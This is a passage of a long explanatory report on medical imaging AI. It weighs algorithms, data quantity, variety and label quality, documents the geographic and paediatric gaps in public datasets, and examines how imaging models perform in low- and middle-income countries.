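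For a foreign model, data from a hospital in a poor country are much like those unfamiliar datasets. Better algorithms may therefore help most where representative data are missing. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck, and the comparison was with a plain U-Net instead of a carefully configured one. Most researchers have not looked for this advantage. Tang and colleagues found that 84% of the papers they reviewed had no test on unfamiliar data.

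### The same angiograms, with and without a good method

Methods can differ more in what they learn from unlabelled images. In *Vascular Anatomy-aware Self-supervised Pre-training for X-ray Angiogram Analysis*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 170,000 angiograms, X-ray pictures of blood vessels filled with dye. They used more than a dozen self-supervised methods to train networks on the same images, then trained each network to outline the heart's arteries using a smaller labelled set.

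A plain U-Net trained without the 170,000 images had a Dice score of 71.4. Two of the methods used the extra images but left the score at about 71. A widely used method from 2022, which hides random patches of an image and has the network fill them in, raised it to 79.4. The team's own version, which concentrates on patches that contain vessels because most of an angiogram is empty background, reached 80.3.

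The method therefore determined whether the images helped at all, although an established method provided most of the benefit and the new one added less than a point. A good method also reduced the need for labels. With a tenth of the labelled images, the team's network did about as well as an nnU-Net trained on all of them without pretraining. Huang and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others, but that would not explain an eight-point difference between older methods.

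The number of images mattered too. Increasing it from 10,000 to 40,000 clearly improved the results, but another increase of about fourfold, to 170,000, improved them less.

### Up to 3.5 million chest X-rays

For *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, a team from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic kept the method the same and increased the number of chest X-rays. They began with two foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Both are encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that summarises it. MedImageInsight (MI2) learns by matching images to their written reports, while RAD-DINO learns from images alone. Anyone can download the original versions. The original MI2 was trained on about 500,000 chest X-rays and other kinds of scan, and the original RAD-DINO on about 840,000 chest X-rays.

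The team trained each encoder further on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, one million and 3.5 million images from Mayo. They then froze the encoders and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise 19 findings, as well as X-rays with no finding. All the classifiers learned from the same 1.5 million labelled X-rays.

The average AUPRC followed a scaling law, a fitted formula for how performance changes as data, model size or computation grows:

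f(x) = αx^k

Here x is the number of Mayo images, f(x) is the average AUPRC, α sets the overall level and k determines how fast performance rises. The fitted k was 0.012 for MI2 and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Doubling the number of images multiplies the AUPRC by 2^k, however many images there were to begin with. For MI2, this factor is 2^0.012, or about 1.008, so an AUPRC of 0.500 would rise by 0.8% to 0.504.

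| Increase in data | Relative gain, MI2 | Relative gain, RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Tenfold | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Hundredfold | 5.7% | 1.9% |

Each doubling brings the same small percentage gain but takes twice as many new images as the one before. To raise MI2's AUPRC by a tenth, the Mayo Clinic would need 1.1^(1/0.012) times as many images, or roughly 2,800 times its current 3.5 million, which is almost ten billion chest X-rays. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve far beyond the data, and rounding in k alone could change it by about a third in either direction. The team similarly concludes that improving the average may take billions of images and that simply collecting more is not an effective way forward.

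The gains on some findings are larger than the average. The table compares the downloadable MI2 with the version trained on reports and images from all 3.5 million Mayo X-rays.

| Finding | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 tasks | 0.503 | 0.528 |
| Rib fracture | 0.451 | 0.518 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.768 | 0.816 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.844 | 0.854 |

Only 2.3% of the X-rays show a rib fracture, and the original model was poor at finding one. With 30,000 Mayo images, MI2 beat the downloadable version at this task, even though that version had learned from far more chest X-rays from elsewhere. MI2 needed 100,000 images to beat it on average across all findings. A hospital with a modest archive may therefore be able to improve on a public model for its own patients, at least for some findings.

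The exponent k includes any gain from extra computation as well as the gain from more images, because the encoders trained for longer on the larger sets, from 20 minutes for 30,000 images to almost 41 hours for 3.5 million. We can also learn little from k about hospitals with few labels, because the classifiers had 1.5 million labelled X-rays at every step.

Even at this scale, the choice of encoder could matter more than the images. The team also used a public dataset to test how well each encoder helps a model trace tubes and catheters inserted into patients. They measured error as the largest gap between the traced shape and the true one. For feeding tubes, the error was 80 with the downloadable MI2 and 59 after MI2 had trained on the images and reports of all 3.5 million Mayo X-rays. It was 39 with the downloadable RAD-DINO, which had seen none of the Mayo images. Switching to RAD-DINO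 reduced the error about twice as much as training MI2 on the Mayo X-rays did. However, RAD-DINO was worse than MI2 at recognising most diseases.

### Mayo images and Vietnamese patients

The team also tested the encoders on VinDr, a public collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam. As before, they trained classifiers on local labelled images (about 8,000 here) and varied only the number of Mayo images used to train the encoders.

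RAD-DINO's average AUPRC over seven findings fell from 0.602 before the Mayo training to 0.577 after training on all 3.5 million images. MI2 improved from 0.520 to 0.589, but it needed more than 100,000 Mayo images to beat its downloadable version. Even at 0.589, it scored below RAD-DINO without Mayo training.

The team suggests that RAD-DINO's original training data happened to resemble the Vietnamese images more than Mayo's did, and that the new training overwrote some of what the encoder had learned. They did not test this explanation. The test set had only about 900 images, and about 65 of them showed tuberculosis. The published margins of error reflect only differences between repeated training runs, not chance variation in which patients were in the test set, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, Mullainathan and Obermeyer expected chest X-rays to transfer well between countries,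 and this result is one reason to doubt that.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a more encouraging result with head CT scans. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, they pretrained a model on 10%, 30% and 100% of 361,663 unlabelled scans from one New York hospital system. Results on a set of Indian scans hardly changed between 10% and 30%, but improved markedly with the full set. They also found that the pretrained model detected bleeding in the Indian patients better after training on New York's labelled scans than after training on 1,120 labelled Indian scans, especially for two kinds of bleeding with few examples in the Indian set.

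This result suggests that local data don't always produce a better model. A thousand or so local scans may contain too few cases of a rare condition for a model to learn it reliably, while 30,000 local X-rays were enough for one task at Mayo. The two experiments differ too much to show how much local data is enough, and Zhu and colleagues' Indian test set was also small, at 236 scans.

### Errors in labels and files

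In an essay for the OECD, Varoquaux and Cheplygina dispute the expectation that a large enough dataset will solve a clinical problem. Some medical questions are hard to frame as machine-learning tasks. Very large datasets also tend to rely on automatic labelling, so collecting more images adds more wrong labels.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina also cite the Alzheimer's studies, in which the larger studies reported lower accuracy. Those studies used different methods, so they don't show that giving a model more scans makes it worse. The Mayo experiment did give the same models more scans, and their average performance on Mayo patients rose. Varoquaux and Cheplygina are just as sceptical about new algorithms, and cite a review of 62 studies on diagnosing COVID-19 from scans that found none with potential for clinical use.

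The Mayo team used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract labels from the reports, and they blame incorrect labels for some of the lowest scores. The automatic labels still helped. Given a list of the tubes in each X-ray along with the report, MI2 needed about 50,000 Mayo images to beat the downloadable version at recognising tubes, instead of the 100,000 it needed with reports alone. For feeding tubes in the tracing test, the error fell from 59 to 50. The benefit surprised the team because MI2 already had millions of reports to learn from. It was clearest for a few types of tube, and on average MI2 with labels was not significantly better than the alternatives.

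Poor record-keeping can also make a large dataset less useful. Fujifilm machines took 38% of the Mayo images, more than any other manufacturer's, yet the models scored 6% lower on them than on images from the highest-scoring manufacturer. The team thinks mislabelled files caused its software to select inferior copies of some Fujifilm images. But the comparison is weak because patients scanned on different machines may not have been equally sick, which alone would change the AUPRC.

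Zhu and colleagues likewise credit careful labels for their model's better performance on a public dataset. Its AUROC was 0.923 on that dataset, which radiologists had labelled, and 0.852 on scans from their own hospital, which the team had labelled using diagnosis codes and medication records. But the AUROC was 0.904 at a Long Island hospital with the same kind of labels and the same ten tasks as their own, which casts doubt on their explanation. The public dataset also covered only bleeding, which may be easier to detect than the tumours and dementia in the other two datasets. A convincing test would be to train the same model on the same scans with good and bad labels, and none of these studies did that.

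### Which scans to add

If adding similar images improves a model little, it may be better to add different ones. There is some evidence for this in pathology, where models analyse microscope slides of tissue. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, reports that the benefit of larger training sets has started to level off in this field. One group matched the performance of Virchow, a leading model, using a carefully selected set of a tenth as many slides. Another model, Atlas, outperformed Virchow with much less data, which its developers had taken from a wider range of scanners, stains and magnifications. These models differ in more than their data, so variety may not fully explain the results.

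Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, ran a more controlled test. They had six kinds of scan: CT and MRI of the abdomen, two types of brain MRI, and CT and PET of the head and neck. (PET shows activity in tissue instead of its structure.) They first trained small models on one kind at a time and fitted a formula to the error:

L = E + C/T^β

L is the error when the model fills in hidden parts of a scan, T is the number of scans the model draws during training, and E is the error that would remain however long it trained. C sets how much error training can remove, and β sets how quickly training removes it. β ranged from 0.21 for one type of brain MRI to 0.76 for PET, so the benefit of extra training varied greatly by scan type.

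They then measured how much a model learns about each kind of scan from the others. For learning one type of brain MRI, 100 abdominal CT scans helped about as much as 32 scans of the brain itself. For learning PET, they helped about as much as four PET scans. The team used these ratios to calculate the mixture with the lowest expected error for a total of 100,000 draws. It consisted of 56% PET scans, which the model could hardly learn about from other kinds of scan, and 24% abdominal CT, which helped it learn about most of the other kinds. The remaining four kinds each made up 5%, the minimum allowed.

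With this mixture, the average error was 0.0264, compared with 0.0365 when the team used each kind of scan in proportion to how many they had. Doubling the budget without changing the proportions would have reduced the error to 0.0233. The better mixture therefore reduced the error by about three quarters as much as doubling the budget would have, without extra training. In later segmentation tasks, it raised Dice scores by 0.6 to 4.7 points. At 200,000 draws the advantage in error had almost disappeared, which suggests that the mixture matters most when training is limited. Because the budget is measured in draws rather than new scans, the experiment provides more direct evidence about how best to use an archive than about what to collect.

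Huang and colleagues also found that the type of image used for pretraining matters. They compared five methods after pretraining on angiograms and on other images, including everyday photographs, ultrasound and chest X-rays. Angiograms always gave better results, by 0.2 to 1.7 Dice points, and in one case 170,000 angiograms beat 500,000 chest X-rays.

The evidence for breadth itself is weaker. In *OpenMedQ*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and Gevaert (2026) trained a model on 14 open datasets covering radiology, pathology, microscopy and written medical questions. On eight new sets of images, its encoder averaged an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.757, while three earlier encoders scored 0.745 or 0.746. The team built their encoder by training one of those three on more than three million further examples, so the small gain could come from quantity as easily as from breadth. On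 breast ultrasound, the new encoder scored lower than the best of the earlier ones, at 0.876 compared with 0.915.

Developers can also choose images based on the mistakes a model makes. Vlontzos, Reynaud and Kainz (2022), in *Is More Data All You Need?*, trained models to grade eye damage from diabetes. When they increased the training set from 100 to 2,000 random images, a previously misclassified image had only about a 10% chance of being classified correctly. Adding images of moderate disease, by contrast, improved results at every dataset size. Their largest set had only 4,000 small greyscale images, but the approach is consistent with the Mayo team's advice to concentrate on rare findings and those that models handle badly.

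### What the results do to the two forms

The choice of method can matter more than the amount of data, so the strong form of the supply-side view is wrong. Adding the same angiograms brought no improvement with one method and eight points with another, and changing the encoder improved the tracing of feeding tubes more than adding millions of X-rays did. A narrower claim still holds, that once developers use an established method well, the latest design often adds little on familiar data.

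The evidence favours adding images that fill a particular gap, either by matching the place of use or by showing something the model has rarely seen. General variety probably helps too. Better labels are plausibly worth the investment, but there is less direct evidence for them. Once a dataset is large, quantity is the lowest priority, though it still matters for a hospital with only a thousand scans. But these experiments mostly varied machines, stains and body parts. None of them added patients from more countries while keeping the number of images fixed, which would be the most relevant test for global health.

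The moderate form compares returns on spending, and a rough calculation shows how much they depend on the buyer. In the invented city, a hospital paid $250,000 to release 20,000 X-rays, or $12.50 each. At that price, doubling Mayo's 3.5 million images would cost about $44 million and raise the average AUPRC from 0.528 to 0.532. The Mayo Clinic would probably gain more by spending the money on methods or on labels for rare findings. By comparison, pretraining the new angiogram model took about ten hours on eight graphics processors, although the researchers' time surely cost far more than the computing.

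At the same price, 30,000 local X-rays would cost a hospital with no usable dataset $375,000. Its staff can download the algorithms free because others have paid to develop them, but nobody else is likely to collect images of its patients. The moderate form is therefore more convincing for hospitals with little data than for the large American ones where its proponents developed it. It is still unproven for either group, because no study has measured the costs and gains of both options in the same hospital.

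## Whose images are in the datasets, and how models perform elsewhere

A hospital without a usable dataset of its own has to rely on models trained on data from other hospitals' patients. Several research groups have studied who those patients are. They agree that Africa is nearly absent from public datasets and that rich countries supply far more than their share. They differ on the size of the imbalance, partly because some count datasets while others count images, patients or countries.

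### Counting the datasets

The largest survey, *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 1,000 open datasets released between 2000 and 2025. It found that most public medical datasets have only thousands of images, whereas the biggest collections of everyday pictures have billions. Even CT-RATE, one of the largest public sets of 3D scans, has only 25,692 chest CTs from 21,304 patients. The survey groups datasets by scan type, task and body part, but narrower reviews are more useful for finding out where the patients live.

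*State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 public datasets containing 47,049 scans. Only 23,746 were original, and the rest were copies from earlier datasets. A developer who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on patients whose scans were in the training data.

The review attributes about 75% of the datasets to the United States, Canada and Europe, 22% to non-Western countries and 9% to China. These shares add up to about 97% if China is one of the non-Western countries, and about 106% if it isn't. The review also attributes 21% of all datasets to the United States, but 15 of the 45 datasets it lists (33%) come from the United States alone. The most likely explanation is that the percentages are shares of all country contributions, so a dataset with scans from six countries counts six times.

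Five of the listed datasets come entirely from China and one from Turkey. No other country outside North America and Europe has its own dataset on the list. Morocco and Brazil appear only as contributors to larger collections. Danaei and colleagues found nothing from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

The review also rated the 22 datasets with at least 100 public scans for bias, and judged 16 to be at high risk of racial bias. A dataset could get this rating simply for coming from one hospital in a racially uniform area, so the rating doesn't show that any model failed. The review also rated whether the patients without a disease included people with conditions that resemble it. It concludes that no dataset did well on this, but its table rates three as low-risk.

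In mammography, the regional balance depends on whether one counts datasets or images. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Kaja Mohideen, Senthil Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026) lists ten major datasets, seven from Europe or the United States and one each from Vietnam, China and India. But the Vietnamese dataset alone has 20,000 images, almost twice as many as the largest American one. Asian datasets hold 24,222 (57%) of the 42,749 images that remain after excluding two datasets with restricted access and one that reissues older American images. One large release can evidently change the balance for a whole type of scan. No dataset on the list is from Africa or Latin America.

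Rana, Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, cite a review of 110 public MRI datasets that found none from LMICs. *Artificial intelligence for prostate MRI* reports that 2,238 of the 3,369 cases in 17 public prostate datasets came from Europe and the United States. Published research can also use unreleased scans. For example, *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* covers models that diagnose psychiatric conditions from brain scans, for which China supplied more participants (14,869) than the United States (12,024). All the participants came from 32 upper-middle-income and high-income countries, none of them in Africa.

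The most encouraging figure comes from eye imaging. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 commercial products approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Manufacturers and independent researchers had tested them on 192 datasets, of which 48 (25%) came from LMICs. That is well below LMICs' share of the world's population, but much better than the figures for CT or MRI.

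However, people used these datasets to test the products, and they don't show which images were used for training. China accounts for 27 of the 192 datasets and India for 15. If all of these are among the 48, only about six came from other LMICs. Without China, the LMIC share falls from 25% to about 11%. A product that did well in Shanghai may be of little use to a hospital in Malawi, even if both countries counted as LMICs.

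### Missing children

Public datasets also include few children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 datasets, of which 117 gave enough information about age. Children made up 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in these datasets, or 0.9%. Children's lower need for scans explains only part of the gap, since they account for 4% of imaging examinations in seven American health systems. For each image of a child, there are about six adult images in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray, and roughly 300 in CT or MRI.

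The problem is also partly geographical. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the world's children and adolescents live in LMICs, and cites a 2021 review in which 82% of machine learning studies in child health came from high-income countries and 3% from LMICs. Pneumonia kills an estimated 700,000 children under five each year in LMICs, yet most models for detecting it have not been validated on patients recruited there for that purpose, according to *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence* (Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues, 2025). That study collected chest X-rays from such patients in Ibadan, Nigeria.

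### What manufacturers disclose

To find out whose images a product was tested on, a hospital can look in the summary that the FDA publishes for each device. Rana and colleagues report that only 3.6% of these summaries disclose race or ethnicity. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, that figure comes from a review of 692 AI devices the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023, so about 25 summaries disclosed this information.

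Disclosure has since improved. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and about 26 of their summaries (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. If the two reviews counted in the same way, manufacturers disclosed this for as many devices in 2024 as in the previous three decades.

That condition may not hold, because reviewers of these documents often disagree. The review of 692 devices found no demographic data for 77.9% of them. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the corresponding figure is 95.5%. The reviewers presumably counted different things as demographic data.

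A manufacturer that omits race from its summary may still have tested its product on a varied group of patients, so missing information should also not be treated as a lack of diversity. Rana and colleagues come close to treating it that way when they write that fewer than 4% of studies submitted to the FDA reported any racial or geographic diversity. Even when race is reported, a hospital in Kampala learns little from knowing that a product works for Black patients in Chicago, whose disease may be at an earlier stage and whose scans come from newer machines. For global health, the country, the hospital and the make of scanner would often be more informative than race.

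The United States is nevertheless the most open of the three markets that Ong and colleagues studied. They found no public record of the clinical evidence behind approvals in Europe or Australia. Published studies provide only some of the missing information. Seven of the 36 eye products had no published test, and studies of the others reported patients' ages for 52% of datasets and their ethnicity for 21%.

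### Why a model may do worse in a new place

A model may still work in a country missing from its training data, depending on how that country differs from the countries included. The most predictable difference is how common the disease is.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% wherever it is used. The chance that a positive result is right is then

PPV = (Se × P) / (Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P))

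where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and P is the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. PPV stands for positive predictive value, another name for precision. The table shows what happens when 10,000 people have the test.

| Prevalence | Cases found | False alarms | Positive results that are right | Cases missed | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 1,990 | 2% | 5 | 99.9% |
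| 10% | 900 | 1,800 | 33% | 100 | 98.6% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 1,200 | 75% | 400 | 92.3% |

A clinic with a prevalence of 10% could reasonably send everyone with a positive result for a confirmatory test, since one in three would have the disease. At 0.5%, it would have to send about 45 people to find one case. The difference comes from prevalence rather than the training data, so a more representative dataset would help only if it raised sensitivity or specificity. The screening van in the earlier example had the same problem.

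When a model moves to a place where the disease is more common, as often happens with infections such as tuberculosis, its positive results become more reliable and its negative results less so. At a prevalence of 40%, one in 13 people with a negative result would be ill. A hospital using the model to rule out disease would therefore be more concerned about missed cases than false alarms.

*Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) provides a real example, though not one involving images. The researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, using records from four British hospital groups and an infectious disease hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. Between 4% and 12% of the British patients had COVID-19, compared with 74.7% of the Vietnamese patients. The researchers chose a threshold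 meant to catch about 90% of cases. In Vietnam, their neural network caught 97% of cases but correctly cleared only 17% of the people without COVID-19. Of its positive results there, 79% were correct, compared with the roughly 75% that would have been correct if every patient had been labelled positive.

The same disease may also look different in different regions. In the public CT datasets, most patients with the most common form of liver cancer come from Western countries, where it usually develops in livers already scarred by hepatitis C, alcohol or metabolic disease. Danaei and colleagues note that in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of East Asia it often develops in unscarred livers, because of chronic hepatitis B or a toxin from mouldy food. These patients are younger and their tumours look different on a scan, so a model trained mostly on tumours in scarred livers could miss them. Danaei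 and colleagues infer this risk from the medical literature and did not test a model for it.

The stage of disease can raise or lower a model's measured performance. Where patients reach hospital late, their tumours are larger and easier to see, so an imported model might seem to do better than it did at home. But a model trained on those patients might do badly in a screening programme, where most tumours are small. A good score in a hospital where most patients are very sick is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in a village clinic in the same district.

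Equipment and technique also affect how models perform. Ong and colleagues found that several eye products performed differently with different cameras, though others did not. Of the 29 products that analyse photographs of the retina, only three had been approved for or tested on handheld cameras, which are cheaper and easier to carry to a rural clinic. All three products approved in the United States may be used only with the cameras named in their approval, while European and Australian approvals had no such restriction. Nievelstein and colleagues point out that X-ray machines in some low-income settings still use film rather than producing digital images.

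Finally, labelling practices may differ. Ong and colleagues looked at 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy. One person labelled the images in 29 datasets, two people in 43, and three or more in 41. The remaining studies did not specify the number. Some teams settled disagreements by majority vote, and others by discussion or by asking a senior doctor.

A model's measured sensitivity depends on which cases doctors count as disease. In an invented example, 20 of 100 eye photographs show obvious disease and ten are borderline, and a model flags only the 20 obvious ones. If the local doctors count only obvious disease, the model's sensitivity is 100%. If they also count the borderline cases, the same output gives a sensitivity of 20 out of 30, or 67%. Before concluding that a model works badly in a new country, researchers need to check that doctors there mean the same thing by the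 diagnosis.

### Fetal ultrasound in five African countries

The best-known experiment of this kind in Africa concerns a fairly simple task: recognising which standard view of the fetus an ultrasound image shows. The operator has to capture these views, such as the head, abdomen, chest and thigh bone, before anyone can take reliable measurements. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this using scans of 1,792 women at two hospitals in Barcelona.

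The team then tested the network on images from 1,008 women in Denmark and from 25 women each in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. They calculated an AUROC for each view against all the others and averaged the results. In Denmark, the average exceeded 0.95 once the team had trained the network on more than 500 Spanish images. In Algeria, it reached 0.979 with more than 1,000. In the other four countries, the results were lower and inconsistent.

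The clinics in Algeria, the exception, used a GE Voluson S8, which the Barcelona hospitals also used, and scanned patients in a similar way. The Egyptian centre had a lower-quality GE machine, and the centres in Ghana, Malawi and Uganda used other brands. Equipment and technique therefore seem to explain more of the difference in performance than whether the patients were African, although the team did not scan the same patients with different machines.

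They then fine-tuned the Spanish network, keeping most of it unchanged and retraining its last four layers on images from up to 12 women at each African site. For comparison, they trained another network on the same African images without any from Spain.

| Country | AUROC, African images only | AUROC, Spanish network after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Egypt | 0.908 | 0.988 |
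| Malawi | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| Ghana | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Uganda | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Images from four to six local women were enough to reach the best performance. Mixing Spanish and African images from the start was less reliable because the result depended heavily on how many Spanish images the team included. The network learned most of what it needed from the Spanish images, and a few local ones adapted it to the machines at each site.

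These results are less secure than they look. The team tested the network on half of each African dataset, which was only 12 or 13 women per country. None of the African datasets included the less common views, and those from Ghana and Uganda also had no images of the chest. The researchers filled these gaps with Spanish images, which may sometimes have made the task easier, because the network could tell some categories apart by how each machine's images look instead of by the anatomy.

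Recognising a view is also much easier than diagnosing a disease. Every pregnancy scan includes a head and an abdomen, so six women provide several examples of each, but they would probably provide none of a heart defect. The study shows that a small local sample can correct for a different machine, but it doesn't show how many patients a hospital would need to correct for a different disease.

A project in Morocco used 172,293 local images, supplemented by public datasets, to train models that measure the fetus and the fluid around it. The researchers then tested the models on new scans of 172 pregnant women at four Moroccan centres. *Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* reports that the models' measurements differed from the practitioners' by less than expert sonographers typically differ from one another. The Spanish experiment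 gives some reason to think that a fine-tuned foreign model might have done as well on a task like this with a fraction of the images.

### Healthy children with "enlarged" hearts

Erdman and colleagues tested how models trained on adults perform on children. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged on a chest X-ray by comparing its width with the width of the chest. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests, so the upper limit of the normal ratio is higher for them.

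The team trained the same kind of network separately on four collections of mostly adult X-rays, two from the United States, one from Spain and one from Hanoi. They adjusted each network's threshold using adult X-rays, then ran it on X-rays of children aged up to ten from a Vietnamese children's hospital. All the children were healthy, so every positive result was a false alarm.

The younger the children were, the more often the networks wrongly classified their hearts as enlarged. The correlation between age and the false alarm rate was −0.93, where −1 is a perfect straight-line decline with age. Nievelstein and colleagues reported an error rate close to 50% for infants. The networks showed no consistent bias by age on healthy adults. Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to resemble that of the adult images did not remove the problem.

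The network trained in Hanoi had the same difficulty as the others, even though it had learned from Vietnamese patients. A dataset from the right country can therefore still be unrepresentative. Collecting another 100,000 X-rays of adults in Hanoi would probably not help Vietnamese infants.

Erdman and colleagues conclude that developers need data from children. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it, because they did not train a network on children to see how much better it would do. A higher threshold for younger patients might have removed many of the false alarms without new training. They also tested only healthy children, so the results don't show how many enlarged hearts the networks would have found.

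### The claim of a 25-point loss

Rana and colleagues make a much stronger claim about Africa. Citing Yang and colleagues, they write that models trained on American and European chest X-rays lose up to 25 percentage points of AUROC in African populations, even after standard transfer learning, which includes the fine-tuning described above.

The cited study doesn't support the claim. It is the COVID-19 study of blood tests and vital signs from Britain and Vietnam, and it includes no chest X-rays or African patients. Its models also weren't trained only on foreign data, since 1,092 of the 42,385 training records were Vietnamese. The figure may have another source, but there is no good reason to repeat it until someone finds one. The error is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about other figures that Rana and colleagues take from elsewhere, such as the absence of LMICs from 110 MRI datasets.

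Yang and colleagues compared a neural network with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. At the British sites, the two were nearly equal, with AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.901 for the neural network and 0.859 to 0.909 for XGBoost. In Vietnam, XGBoost scored 0.836 and the neural network only 0.723. Using XGBoost on the same data would thus have avoided most of the neural network's drop in performance there. This fits the earlier evidence from segmentation that the choice of method can matter more on unfamiliar data.

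The Vietnamese test set had only 364 patients, from intensive care, while the British patients came mostly from emergency departments. Some of the gap therefore reflects differences in how sick the patients were. A comparison between two emergency departments might have shown a smaller loss, or none.

Other recent tests have found smaller losses than Rana and colleagues suggest. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies from 2022 to 2025 in which researchers tested a model at new sites. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that used chest CT to distinguish COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer model. A model that finds multiple sclerosis on brain MRI scored 0.933 at new sites when its developers had added artificially generated images to the training data, but 0.836 when they had not.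 The review covered very few studies and did not focus on LMICs, so it mainly shows that a model can move to a new site without a large loss.

A 2026 trial protocol from Brazil, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, reports results for 1,092 chest X-rays that the developers had not used in training. The model's AUROC was 0.84 for tuberculosis and 0.89 for any abnormality in the lungs. Among individual findings, it ranged from 0.81 for a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) to 0.96 for pneumothorax. At the chosen threshold, the model detected every pneumothorax but only 55% of the cases of atelectasis. An average over all findings would have hidden this difference, so a hospital should ask how well a model detects the conditions it expects to see.

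### How alike are X-rays from India and San Francisco?

The COVID-19 study gives some support to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's expectation that chest X-rays from the two places would look much alike. The two measurements whose distributions differed most between Britain and Vietnam were breathing rate and temperature, both of which staff take by hand. Yang and colleagues suggest that busy nurses may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and the Vietnamese hospital used non-digital thermometers under the arm. Blood counts, which come from a machine, differed less. X-rays also come from a machine, so they would probably differ less than measurements taken by hand.

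The remark is most convincing for X-rays of adults taken on modern digital machines. It is much weaker for ultrasound, where the operator chooses the angle and the machines vary more, as the fetal study shows. It also doesn't cover children, or diseases such as liver cancer that develop differently in different regions. There is some contrary evidence even for adult chest X-rays, since one of the two Mayo encoders got worse on Vietnamese images as it was trained on more American ones.

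Images that look the same can also call for different decisions. A faint shadow at the top of the lung is more likely to be tuberculosis in a district where the disease is common, even when the X-ray machines are similar. And if doctors' diagnoses vary more than their images do, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer believe, then reliable diagnoses are the part of a dataset that is hardest to reuse elsewhere. A hospital in Tamil Nadu could train a model on X-rays from San Francisco, but it would still need some of its own patients, with diagnoses it trusts, to find out whether the model works there.

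## Steps in building a representative dataset in a low-resource hospital

A hospital that wants to test an imported model on its own patients rarely has the data ready. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who develop AI for health care, farming and other fields where errors can do serious harm, and 74% of them had collected data from scratch. Those in the United States mostly adapted existing sources, while most of those in India and in East and West Africa gathered their own data with local partners. Many said they were unprepared for the task.

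Suppose a district hospital wants to know how well a model detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The table lists the steps in roughly the order the hospital's staff would do them.

| Step | What staff start with | What they produce | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the target population | The intended use of the model | A rule for whom to include, and how many | Doctors and a statistician |
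| Acquire images | Patients and a working machine | Digital X-rays | Radiographers |
| Store | Images on the X-ray machine | A searchable archive with a backup | IT staff |
| Retrieve | The archive and the inclusion rule | Copies of the right images | IT staff and a data manager |
| Remove identifiers | Images with names and dates of birth | Images with study codes | Data manager |
| Link outcomes | Study codes and laboratory records | Images matched to test results | Data manager and clerks |
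| Label | Images, reports and test results | One or more answers for each image | Radiologists and laboratory staff |
| Settle disagreements | Conflicting answers | A final label | A further radiologist or a panel |
| Document | Notes from every earlier step | A description of patients, machines and labels | Everyone involved |
| Host and update | The finished files | A usable version, and later corrections | Data manager |

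In a small hospital, one or two people may fill most of these roles on top of their usual jobs.

### Deciding whom the dataset should represent

Which patients the dataset should include depends on how the hospital will use the model. If the model will only sort coughing patients who come for an X-ray, those patients are the target population, and the hospital's archive may represent them well. If health workers will take the model to villages to screen people who feel healthy, the target population is everyone in those villages, including the many who have never had an X-ray.

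Developers often skip this step. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners tended to assume their data were representative, and consulted doctors or other experts mostly after a model had failed.

For village screening, the archive would have selection bias, a systematic difference between the people in a dataset and the people it should represent. An archive includes only people who could reach a scanner and pay for the scan. *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* reports that cost is a substantial barrier for stroke patients even where a hospital has a scanner. Distance is another barrier. In Ghana and Tanzania, most advanced imaging equipment is near the largest cities, according to *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa*. Brazil has about 132 radiologists per million people in its southeast but fewer than 50 in the north, according to *Radiology in Brazil and the global resolution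 on strengthening medical imaging*.

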